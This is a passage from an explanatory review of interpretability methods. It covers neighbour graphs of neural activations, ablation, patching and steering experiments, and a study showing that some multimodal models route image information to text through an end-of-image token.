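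The results are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues, because inter-layer persistence covers many layers while the neighbour rule compares only adjacent ones, and because the published comparison has no random baseline. Together, the two studies suggest that neighbour graphs can indicate which part of a network to try removing, but the choice of individual layers needs testing. Hryniowski and Wong's suggestion that LeNet-5 could do without its third convolution also still needs testing.

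### What an intervention adds

Removing a layer shows whether the output depends on it, and more precise interventions can show which activations matter. Ablation deletes part of an activation vector or replaces that part with an average. Activation patching replaces it with the corresponding activations from another input, and steering adds a chosen vector to the activations. Researchers can then rebuild the neighbour lists at the altered layer and later ones, and check whether the lists change along with the output.

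| | Output changes | Output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours change | The output may depend on the arrangement, or on something else that the intervention altered | The output doesn't need this part of the arrangement, at least for these inputs |
| Neighbours stay the same | The output depends on something the neighbour lists miss | The intervention may have been too weak, or other activations may compensate |

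Steering can change a network's output without changing the nearest-neighbour graph. Adding the same vector to every photograph's activations at the last hidden layer leaves all Euclidean distances there unchanged. But if the vector is large enough and points towards "cat", the network will classify every photograph as a cat.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that ablation and patching can also disagree. Suppose a model answers "no" whenever a score is below zero, and two components each contribute −0.5. Ablating either one removes its contribution and leaves a score of −0.5, so the answer is still "no" and neither component is necessary for it. Patching either one with a contribution of +1 from another input raises the score to 0.5 and changes the answer.

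Patched activations may also be incompatible with the rest of the input, so the output could change because the combination is unnatural. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining patching with ablation, new prompts and controls that patch unrelated activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about interventions that produce unusual activations. The graph can help detect these activations. If a patched vector is much farther from its nearest neighbours than ordinary vectors are from theirs, the model is probably in an unusual state.

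*From Edges to Depth* (2026) has a good design for controls. It studies a vision transformer in which a linear probe can recover depth, meaning how far away parts of a scene are. The experiment removes the probe's direction ŵ from each activation vector h:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The paper removes the depth direction, then repeats the removal with ten random directions. If removing the depth direction does much more damage, the loss of one arbitrary direction can't explain the effect. The paper also swaps only the depth component between the images in each of 20 pairs, leaving the other 767 dimensions unchanged, and measures how far the depth readings at later layers shift to match the swap. The same approach would work for neighbours: one could remove a direction that separates two groups in the graph, rebuild the graph at every later layer, and compare the result with that of removing random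 directions.

Swapping activations between two samples is especially informative when the samples are neighbours. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) studies ambiguous words that have similar representations in two contexts but lead to different predictions. At each layer, the experiment moves the word's activation vector from one context to the other, then checks how many of the ten most likely next tokens match those of the original context. A large effect would show that the model's predictions depend on small differences between the two vectors.

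### One token between image and text

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) used a neighbour graph to find a possible cause of a model's answers, then tested it with interventions. They studied how information about an image reaches the text in models that process both. Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch on images and text together and can generate both, while LLaVA is a language model that was later adapted to images.

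Each model was given 10,000 photographs of animals, 100 from each of 100 classes, each followed by an unfinished sentence about which animal it was. Label agreement was then measured for different tokens with k = 30, where the chance level is about 0.01. In Chameleon-7B, label agreement for the special end-of-image token rose above 0.4 after the first few layers and stayed high. In Emu3, it rose above 0.25. In LLaVA, it started at about 0.2 and fell below 0.1, while the ordinary image tokens stayed above 0.4.

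Serra and colleagues tested whether the models used these tokens by blocking attention from the text to either the end-of-image token or all the other image tokens.

| Model | Text cannot attend to | Questions (VQAv2) | Captions (MS-COCO) | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | No restriction | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Chameleon-7B | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Chameleon-7B | Other image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
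| Emu3 | No restriction | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Emu3 | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Emu3 | Other image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA | No restriction | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| LLaVA | Other image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The ImageNet score apparently measures label agreement again, so in Chameleon the neighbours and the answers got worse together. The result is less clear for Emu3, where the other image tokens mattered more than the end-of-image token for answering questions, though not for captions.

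Label agreement was more useful here than attention for judging which image tokens the model relied on. In the middle and last layers of Chameleon, 66–86% of the attention from text to the image went to the last image token, whose label agreement was near zero. Blocking that token and all the other ordinary image tokens did not change the ImageNet score.

Serra and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer. For ten pairs of animal classes, with 100 photographs per class, they replaced the end-of-image token's activation vector at one layer with the vector from a photograph of the other class. At the best layers, the other animal became the more likely answer in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. They also measured the overlap between the resulting answer distribution and the one for the other photograph, where 1 means identical. This peaked at 0.86 in Chameleon and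 0.70 in Emu3. In LLaVA, the swap had no measurable effect.

Swapping the end-of-image token's vector gives strong evidence that Chameleon's answers depend on that token, but weaker evidence that they depend on which photographs are neighbours there, because the swap replaced the whole vector. A more specific test would use vectors that differ only in directions later layers hardly use. If the neighbours changed and the answer stayed the same, the model would be relying on something else in the vector.

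### Similar answers from different representations

Training can reduce the models' dependence on the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the models with this token hidden from the text. The models learned to use other image tokens, and their performance on questions and captions gradually approached normal with the token still blocked. The same ability can therefore rely on different activations.

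Another example is Llama 3 8B, which in Doimo and colleagues' study answered 65.1% of exam questions correctly with five examples in the prompt and 64.8% after fine-tuning. The groups of questions differed in whether they matched subjects or answers, as described earlier, and in how clearly they were separated. In the first half of the network, about 60% of the questions were in regions dense enough to assign them reliably to a group with prompting, compared with about 20% after fine-tuning.

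The two versions are equally accurate but may give different answers. If they made their mistakes on different questions, one could be right and the other wrong on as many as 70% of all questions. The result shows that two quite different arrangements can support the same level of performance, but not that they compute the same function.

Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Smith et al. and Kumar et al., which found that models can agree in function even when their representations don't match. For neighbour graphs, the most direct test would compare two models' answers to each question and measure how much that question's neighbours overlap between the models. If the models gave nearly all the same answers but shared few neighbours, that would be much better evidence of such a mismatch than equal accuracy.
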